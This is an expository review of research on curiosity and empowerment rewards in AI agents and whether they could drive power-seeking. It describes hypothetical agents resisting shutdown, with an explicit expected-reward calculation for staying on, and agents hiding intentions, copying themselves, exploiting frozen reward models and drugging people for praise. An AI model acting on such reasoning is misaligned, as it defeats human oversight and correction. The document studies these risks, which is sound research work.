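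Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, objects that people want power mostly so they can use it. A voucher for any one of eight meals gives its holder 3 bits of choice, and eating one of the meals reduces this to zero. An AI that always acts to increase people's later options would have them keep the voucher forever. Byrnes expects it to go further and change people so that they no longer want the meal. If automatic contracts coordinated people better than feelings of trust and friendship do, the AI might set up the contracts and remove those feelings. People would then have more power, but they would have lost something they wanted it for.

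Cannell agrees that empowerment stands in only for long-term wishes, which is why his title says "almost". He suggests that the AI also learn people's short-term wishes and how they weigh the present against the future. Another of his suggestions is to have the AI maximise people's power at a fixed date. If that date were 2048, the AI would have no reason to care what people did with their power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that a stable goal of this kind would avoid the particular problem he raised. But the AI would still have a reason to discourage people from using up their power in 2047. Learning people's short-term wishes, meanwhile, requires a model of what people want, which the approach was supposed to make unnecessary. Byrnes suspects that with a good enough model, the reward for empowerment would add nothing or do harm, since an AI that cared about human flourishing would give people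 power anyway.

The two also disagree about how an AI would treat human nature. Cannell expects a cautious definition of "humanity" to stop the AI from altering people too much, and argues that any workable plan needs such a definition. That may be right, but protecting human values would then depend largely on a definition that nobody has written down.

In the discussion of Cannell's essay, one commenter took the hovering copilot as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell answered that the game is too short. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would preserve far more options than hovering until the fuel ran out. The dead-end experiment supports him, since helpers that looked further ahead stopped blocking the way. But looking further ahead makes the voucher problem worse, because an AI that counts options over a lifetime has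 more reason to oppose anything that uses them up. The commenter doubted that any single cutoff would avoid both problems.

Some of the decisions people value most are meant to close off options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that can't travel as freely after having a child, and they don't want an assistant to prevent that choice. Commenters on Cannell's essay mention environmentalists who tie themselves to a tree and, as the hardest case, a person who decides to die after centuries of life. Cannell thinks an AI with the right values would prevent suicide anyway, partly because most people who feel suicidal would rather be free of their suffering. The case still shows that rewarding an AI for widening people's options can lead it to overrule a person's considered refusal, so an assistant would need a separate rule for when to give way.

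### Whose options count

An agent that opens doors for one person may close them for another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant together in small grids with walls and boxes. The assistant's reward depended only on the user. The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities and counted those in which the bystander lost influence:

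| What the assistant could do | Assistant increases the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives are statistically significant only in the last two rows, where empowerment did much less harm than goal inference. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowering assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to interfere.

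Other harm came from the assistant's indifference to the bystander. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. The bystander was no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing. The percentages therefore include failures to help as well as damage.

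To address this, the researchers added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's reward in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. When both people's empowerment is weighted equally, a large gain for one can still outweigh a smaller loss for the other.

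Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed a total that limits such trades. For each person, they start with every goal the person might have and the chance C of attaining it, reduced if it would take a long time. The person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over the possible goals. Eight goals with a 50% chance each therefore count as much as two certain ones. In its simplest form, their total for a group is

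P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

where the sum now runs over people. If a user and a bystander have 4 bits each, P is 3. Suppose an assistant could raise the user to 8 bits by reducing the bystander to 3. Simple addition favours this, because the sum rises from 8 to 11, but P falls to 2.96. In fact no gain for the user, however large, would make up for that one lost bit.

Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI with this objective would also follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. So far this is theory, and they leave the experiments to a companion paper. But the protection is so strong that, in the example, a bystander who would lose a single bit could block any improvement for the user, even if the bystander hardly cared about that bit.

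### What the agent has to know about people

An agent can help people without knowing their goals, but it still needs to know what they are able to do. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls several doors. One door is too small for the person to walk through, and another leads somewhere the person can already go, so opening either gives them no new options. A robot that didn't know the person's size would count the small door as an option.

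People's abilities are harder to judge outside a grid. Cannell points out that anyone could type certain strings of characters today that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A measure that counts every possible sequence of actions treats that money as within their reach. People cannot find those strings, so a useful measure has to consider what they know and can work out. Heitzig and Potham handle this by modeling how people pursue a given goal, including the mistakes they make. If the model underestimates someone, the AI may not offer choices that the person could use.

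Measuring what people do avoids some of these guesses but creates another problem. Immediate choice, the measure used in the foraging and tag games, is highest when the leader's next action is least predictable. A leader that picks at random among five actions scores 2.32 bits, while one that takes a single action 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other four scores 0.67. A helper could therefore raise its reward by confusing the leader. Effective empowerment is less vulnerable to this, since the person's actions must also affect the future, but someone who always does the same thing in a given situation scores zero however many options they have. Franzmeyer and colleagues found no sign of such confusion in their games, but they calculated the reward directly from the leader's policy, which nobody can do with a person.

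Cannell notes that an agent starting from random weights cannot steer towards more options until it can predict the consequences of its own actions, so its training would still have to begin with something like curiosity.

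## Whether the problem grows serious as agents become more capable

Curiosity does little harm in a simulated ant, which cannot affect the people running the simulation. But Laskin and colleagues warn that the mismatch between reward-free pretraining and human intent could matter more as robots improve. The experiments described so far give little evidence on this, because people could easily switch off every agent in them. The case for long-term concern therefore depends mostly on arguments about what a more capable agent would gain by acting against people's wishes.

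### Why a curious agent might seek control

An instrumental goal, such as getting money or staying switched on, is one an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* that curiosity leads to such goals. A capable agent may realize that people might not give it enough new and interesting things to do. It can avoid this by gaining control of its situation, so that it can explore without anyone's permission.

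Suppose a robot earns 10 points of novelty reward a day, and its owners plan to switch it off after 30 days. Running for another 270 days would earn it 2,700 more points. If it spends five days looking for a way to stay on, it gives up 50 points, so the attempt raises its expected reward if the chance of success is more than about 2% and failure brings no other penalty.

The calculation applies only to an agent that looks far ahead and understands its owners' plans. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% as much as an immediate one, and a robot that acts 20 times a second takes 1,000 steps in under a minute. Such a robot has no reason to avoid being switched off tomorrow. But longer horizons and better world models make agents more useful, so developers have good reasons to build agents with both.

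Developers could try leaving curiosity out, but Byrnes thinks a capable AI may not work without it. He adds that an AI with the goal of designing a better solar cell would also have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. If he is right, the danger comes from capable agents with long-term goals of almost any kind. Reward-free pretraining would then increase the danger only if it left an agent with such a goal.

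Developers now correct agents by trial and error. If an agent misbehaves, as the CoastRunners boat did, they switch it off, change the reward and train it again. In *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, Byrnes predicts that this will keep working until agents plan well enough to treat a shutdown as an obstacle. An agent might then hide its intentions, or copy itself to another computer before anyone noticed a problem. He expects the change to be abrupt, so a long record of successful corrections would not show that the next one will work.

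### LeCun's built-in drives

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed giving an AI several drives. In the passages Byrnes quotes from LeCun's position paper, an "intrinsic cost" module measures the agent's momentary discomfort as a single number. The agent predicts the results of possible actions and picks the ones that keep this number low over the long run. Designers fix the module in advance, and the agent cannot change it by learning. LeCun intends this to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

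For a robot, a full battery, a new situation or a visible effect on the world would lower the cost. Extreme heat, excessive force on its body and handling dangerous tools would raise it. LeCun also suggests social drives that would make the robot find human company and praise rewarding, feel good when people nearby are happy, and feel bad when they are in pain. On this view, curiosity is one drive among several, and the others can restrain it, as they do in most people. These drives are intrinsic rewards, but designers would choose them with people in mind, much as Li and colleagues added penalties to protect their humanoid robot.

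Byrnes objects that several of the drives work against human control. For example, a robot that needs a full battery is better off if it can recharge without asking. Other drives might also outweigh the social ones. If a new experience lowers the cost by 3 and a person's distress raises it by 2, the robot still pursues the experience.

A larger problem is that LeCun does not explain how to build the social drives, so Byrnes had to guess. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate from 1 to 10 whether the robot is with people, whether they are joyful, whether they are praising it and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted total of these ratings. Developers then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

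An AI could get a very high score from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they kept thanking it. Byrnes does not say that the AI would necessarily do this, since people also avoid drugs they know they would enjoy, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to avoid doing something similar. It might also edit films of happy people until an odd texture in the image produced an abnormally high score. In both cases, the network has to judge scenes unlike those it learned from, while the AI searches for scenes that the network misjudges.

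Small experiments have produced both kinds of error. DoDont's classifier gave high scores to new flips. Zhao, Kang and colleagues rewarded a language model for confidence, and it learned to exploit the judge when the judge was frozen, but not when the judge changed along with the model. LeCun wants a frozen module because it cannot drift, but a frozen module also gives the agent a fixed target to exploit.

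Kind people exist, so some set of built-in rewards can work. Byrnes agrees but says nobody knows what those rewards are in the human brain. His detailed objections apply to a design he had to reconstruct from a few phrases, and he invites LeCun to describe a better one.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of the claim that agents with very different goals would seek power. They define the power of a state s as how well a perfect agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

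POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a randomly drawn reward function, V\*(s) is the most total reward the agent can expect under R when it starts in s, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among three has 3/4.

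The result about shutdown comes from counting the ways of assigning rewards that would lead an agent to avoid it. Suppose an agent could remain for good in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that a similar majority exists in many environments. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

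Turner and colleagues note that, by the same reasoning, an optimal agent will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would leave the agent with fewer options.

The proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that can observe everything relevant, and a perfect policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents rarely have perfect policies, and they do not claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They give an example in which seeking power is a detour that most goals do not favour. They do not yet know when an agent that gains power takes it from others.

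The theorems do not directly cover curiosity, because they require each state to have a fixed reward, and a reward for novelty changes with past visits. Adding a record of those visits to the state would not help, since no state would then repeat, and the shutdown result depends on states where the agent can stay. The theorems fit a finished skill better, because once training stops changing the discriminator, Eysenbach and colleagues' formula gives every state a fixed reward for each skill. But the theorems hold for most ways of assigning rewards to states, not all, and a particular skill may be an exception. For example, a robot rewarded for lying still has little reason to resist being switched off.

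A simpler argument leads to much the same conclusion for a curious agent, because an agent that is switched off discovers nothing new. Turner and colleagues cite Burda and colleagues' Atari experiments as a case where avoiding death helps curiosity. But those agents avoided death because it returned them to a familiar screen, and Song and colleagues' agents sought death when a flashing screen followed it. Whether a curious agent avoids shutdown therefore depends partly on what it experiences, or expects to experience, when it is shut down.

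Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the results to agents that are far from optimal, including some that learn from their environment. But in May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the theorems. He called the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in reinforcement learning. Training on a reward changes an agent's behaviour, but the agent does not necessarily come to pursue that reward as a goal.

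### Agents rewarded for their own power

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has reason to seek power even without any further goal. Its reward is its influence over its own future, which it loses if someone switches it off. It can also gain by limiting what people do.

Suppose a robot can leave a door open or closed. If nobody else touches the door, the robot has 1 bit of influence over it. If a person reverses the robot's choice 10% of the time, that influence drops to about 0.53 bits, because the robot's action no longer settles the outcome. The robot can regain the lost 0.47 bits by keeping the person away from the door. It loses this influence even if the person isn't hostile, because it can't predict when the person will intervene.

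Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that power-seeking can come directly from an intrinsic reward. They imagine an agent choosing between two regions with equal short-term reward, one of which gives it more control. An agent that cares only about the external reward might be indifferent, whereas one that seeks empowerment prefers the region that gives it more control.

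They also make a stronger claim about AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and would be impossible to build. They study a version that learns by predicting its own actions, and they write its estimated empowerment as

Ê = I − D

where I is the information that the agent's actions carry about what follows, and D is the gap between its learned policy and the optimal one. The gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns, from which they conclude that such an agent maximises empowerment. But closing the gap only makes the estimate equal to I. It does not show that the agent moves to places where I is larger. The argument about an agent with an explicit empowerment reward is sound without this step, though neither argument comes with an experiment.

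How drastically such an agent would act depends on how many steps ahead it considers. Klyubin and colleagues' grid-world agent considered five, so it had a reason to stay near a box but would have none to prevent a shutdown planned for the following week.

### The danger of trying everything

Even an agent that has no use for power may destroy itself by exploring. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that, in any computable environment, eventually do as well as is still possible from their current situation. They prove that for any event, such an agent will either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it cannot destroy itself.

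The proof relies on the agent never being able to rule out that another attempt at an action would bring a large reward. Suppose it stops trying some action after 100 attempts. There is a possible environment, identical to the real one so far, in which attempt 101 brings the highest reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must keep trying. If each attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 attempts and under 1% after 500. Cohen and colleagues assume that the real environment offers no such permanent reward, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

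The event could equally be the destruction of every vase in the house. But the theorem concerns unlimited time and a standard of performance that no practical agent has to meet, whereas URLB's agents stop exploring after 2 million steps. The agents in the theorem also have an external reward, although two of the designs that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore by choosing the actions they expect to learn most from, which is close to curiosity. The lesson for robots is that trial and error is a poor way to learn about irreversible events. Much reinforcement learning research assumes an agent can recover from every mistake, as it can in a simulator that resets.

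An external reward can give an agent a reason to stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another action gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 after that, or else never gives any reward. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile because it raises the expected value to about 0.59. If the action still fails at step 100, trying it again later is worth less than 0.46, so the agent does better to give up on it. An agent with only a curiosity reward has no safe reward to lose by exploring, so its main reason for caution is that being destroyed would end its discoveries.

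As a solution, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. This protects people only if the mentor avoids the dangers they care about, so the agent depends on the mentor's behaviour for the human intent that its curiosity doesn't provide.

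### Whether people are interesting enough to keep

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make a powerful AI safe. When he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes his argument that an AI that wants to understand the universe will favour humanity because people are interesting, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Musk prefers this to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

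In another version of the idea, undated and listed on the quotation site Quotewise, Musk says an AI will care about people if it cares about truth, curiosity and beauty. Marcus quotes him in *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"* as saying that truth alone is the route to safe AI. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it was not.

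Musk's claim has a reasonable argument behind it. An AI that destroyed humanity would lose a rich source of discoveries, because people, unlike rocks, keep producing new languages, machines and jokes. If the AI were unsure what it might still learn from people, it would have a reason to wait.

Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. Even if human happiness interested it for a while, it would eventually learn enough and move on.

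The formulas for curiosity support the last point. Under Hou and colleagues' reward for learning progress, the agent stops being rewarded for anything it has learned to predict as well as it can, and that would include people. Under a reward for prediction error, people stay interesting only while they are hard to predict, and they have to compete with random noise, which is always unpredictable. Alexander makes a similar point about noise and suspects most formal definitions of curiosity would favour something people find very boring.

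Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the curiosity Musk has in mind. An AI rewarded for acting curious may explore jungles and send probes to Neptune, but it may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and later order it to stop. An AI built to be curious above all else might not stop.

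Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach similar conclusions in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They write that an AI that valued truth above all else would be lethal, because healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. They also doubt that training an AI to seek truth would make it care about truth. They cite as evidence xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after receiving instructions not to avoid well-supported but politically incorrect claims. The incident shows that a written instruction can go badly wrong, but it provides little evidence about curiosity as a reward, because Grok is a language model responding to a prompt.

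This is all speculation, since nobody has built such a machine. But Musk's claim is true only if people remain among the most interesting things available to it and the best way to study them is to leave them free and well. None of the intrinsic rewards described so far guarantees either condition.

### The case against alarm

The observed failures of reward-free agents are modest, such as simulated cheetahs rolling, robot arms waving and game characters staring at televisions. Inferring from these failures that an AI would resist shutdown requires assuming planning abilities that none of the agents had. The absence of worse failures is also little reassurance about more capable agents, because an agent that cannot understand a shutdown cannot try to resist it.

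A stronger reason for calm is that an agent can learn a repertoire of skills without acquiring a lasting drive. In URLB-style pretraining, the learning algorithm uses the intrinsic reward to adjust the policy, but the finished policy turns observations into actions without calculating that reward. A skill for running backwards, for example, includes no plan to seek more novelty later. Byrnes's argument applies instead to agents that keep using a cost or a learned estimate of future reward to choose between plans. LeCun's proposal has this form, and so would a household robot that kept exploring after its owner bought it. Fine-tuning might leave some habits in place, such as rolling, but such habits are very different from a plan to stay in control.

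The most capable AI systems also learn from people, and Byrnes accepts that this makes a difference. He was replying to Silver and Sutton, two reinforcement-learning researchers who expect future AI to learn mainly from its own experience. He argues that a language model in pretraining learns to write what people write, so it takes on much of their ordinary decency, and if it seems nice, that is some evidence that it is. By contrast, a robot that watches someone queue for ice cream learns only that queueing leads to ice cream. It has no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream, and no reason to respect the queue if it can safely push in.

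Byrnes adds that human influence may weaken as language models gain more of their abilities from reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues measured a loss of refusals after self-training, which is consistent with this but does not show that the models seek power.

Reward-free methods do not appear to be common in practical robotics. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026) describes robots that set their own goals from novelty, surprise or improving competence as remote from the needs of applied robotics, where developers mostly build machines for a particular purpose. This is an expert judgement rather than a survey, but co-author Richard Duro helps develop such robots and has little reason to understate their use. Van Lier and colleagues still expect the techniques to help where nobody can specify the tasks or surroundings in advance. Homes are an obvious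 example.

Current practice may also change quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares recall LeCun saying in 2023 that companies would not give agency to systems as hard to steer as language models, but companies now sell language models as agents.

### Testing frontier models for curiosity

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 leading language models for five motives that could lead them away from human intent. One is curiosity, which they define as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or the model's permissions. The others are self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval at the expense of truth or safety.

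The study used two measures of curiosity. The first was how often each model asked for clarification when given an ambiguous request. The second was how often it chose to explore something unknown in multiple-choice questions where exploring reduced safety.

Curiosity scores were generally low. On a scale from 0 to 1, many models scored around 0.5 or higher for sycophancy and bias in favour of AI. Scores for self-preservation and power-seeking fell in between and varied considerably across models. Huang and colleagues also trained one model in several ways to reduce these motives. Targeting only the motives that scored above 0.3, which excluded curiosity, lowered the model's failure rate in simulated risk scenarios from 32% to 25%, as much as targeting all five did.

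The clarification test is an odd measure of risk because a high score could indicate good behaviour. An assistant that asks what a vague request means is usually doing what its user would want, and Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' robots misunderstood people less when they asked questions. The multiple-choice test is closer to the concern, but choosing an answer is different from exploring during real work.

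The results also do not show what a reward-free agent would do, because these models were trained on human text and human feedback. They suggest that models trained this way are not especially curious in the risky sense, and that self-preservation and power-seeking can appear without reward-free pretraining. The second point supports Byrnes's view that many kinds of goal lead to self-preservation and power-seeking. Among the Qwen models, versions that reason before answering scored 18% to 33% higher on the five motives combined than versions that do not. This is weak evidence that more capable models become more curious, because the increase was largest for bias in favour of AI.

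### What level of risk is acceptable

Van Lier and colleagues think researchers are wrong to aim for perfect alignment. People disagree about values, their values change, and nobody can describe them completely to a machine. Some misalignment will remain, so the practical task is to decide when the risk is acceptable. They compare a robot with a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, but a soft surface and a low climbing frame keep most falls from doing much damage.

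Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions. The risk must be limited, which depends on its probability, its severity, how many people it affects and whether the harm is reversible. Someone must be able to justify it publicly, including to the people who bear it, so a small risk may be unacceptable if it falls entirely on care workers. And people must be able to revise the assessment as they learn more. Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages, testing them in public settings before anyone uses them at home, and would stop if the risk proved too great.

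These conditions are sensible for a robot that sometimes drops a cup, and they are much easier to meet than perfect alignment. They also suit reward-free pretraining, since developers could let a robot explore freely in a simulator and restrict it more near people. Van Lier and colleagues point out that people live safely with animals that do not share their values, because they know roughly what the animals can and cannot do. A curious robot is harder to assess because its abilities keep growing, so an earlier assessment may no longer apply.

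The approach also assumes that people can still intervene when an assessment is wrong. Van Lier and colleagues consider it a remote possibility that a robot would override its assigned goals, and they set it aside. Byrnes considers it the main danger. If he is right about capable agents, such a robot would fail the test for limited risk, and people could not safely wait for an incident before revising the assessment.

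### The facts that would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about which agents people will build. Byrnes's argument about curiosity will apply to few future systems if they keep learning mostly from human data and use intrinsic rewards only for a short training phase. It will apply to many more if companies build agents that learn mainly from experience and keep seeking novelty while they work. Silver, Sutton and Byrnes all expect agents that learn mainly from experience, but Byrnes disagrees with the other two about whether such agents would be safe.

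The sides also disagree about how agents will respond to correction, and researchers could begin to test this by training curious agents in a simulated building where an operator regularly switches them off. Each agent could block the switch if it first gave up some of its exploring time. The agents would need to learn what the switch does, and the researchers would vary how far ahead the agents plan. Byrnes's argument implies that agents will block the switch more often as they plan further ahead, until nearly all do so whenever it lets them discover more overall.

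The researchers could then turn off the curiosity reward, train the same agents on an ordinary task and reward them equally whether or not the operator switches them off. If these agents kept blocking the switch, and agents that had skipped the curiosity phase did not, a drive from pretraining would have outlasted its reward. If they stopped, that would support the view that pretraining leaves skills but no lasting goal. Another group could have LeCun's kind of social drive, such as a penalty whenever the operator is frustrated. The important test for that group would involve buildings and operators unlike any in its training, where Byrnes expects such drives to fail.
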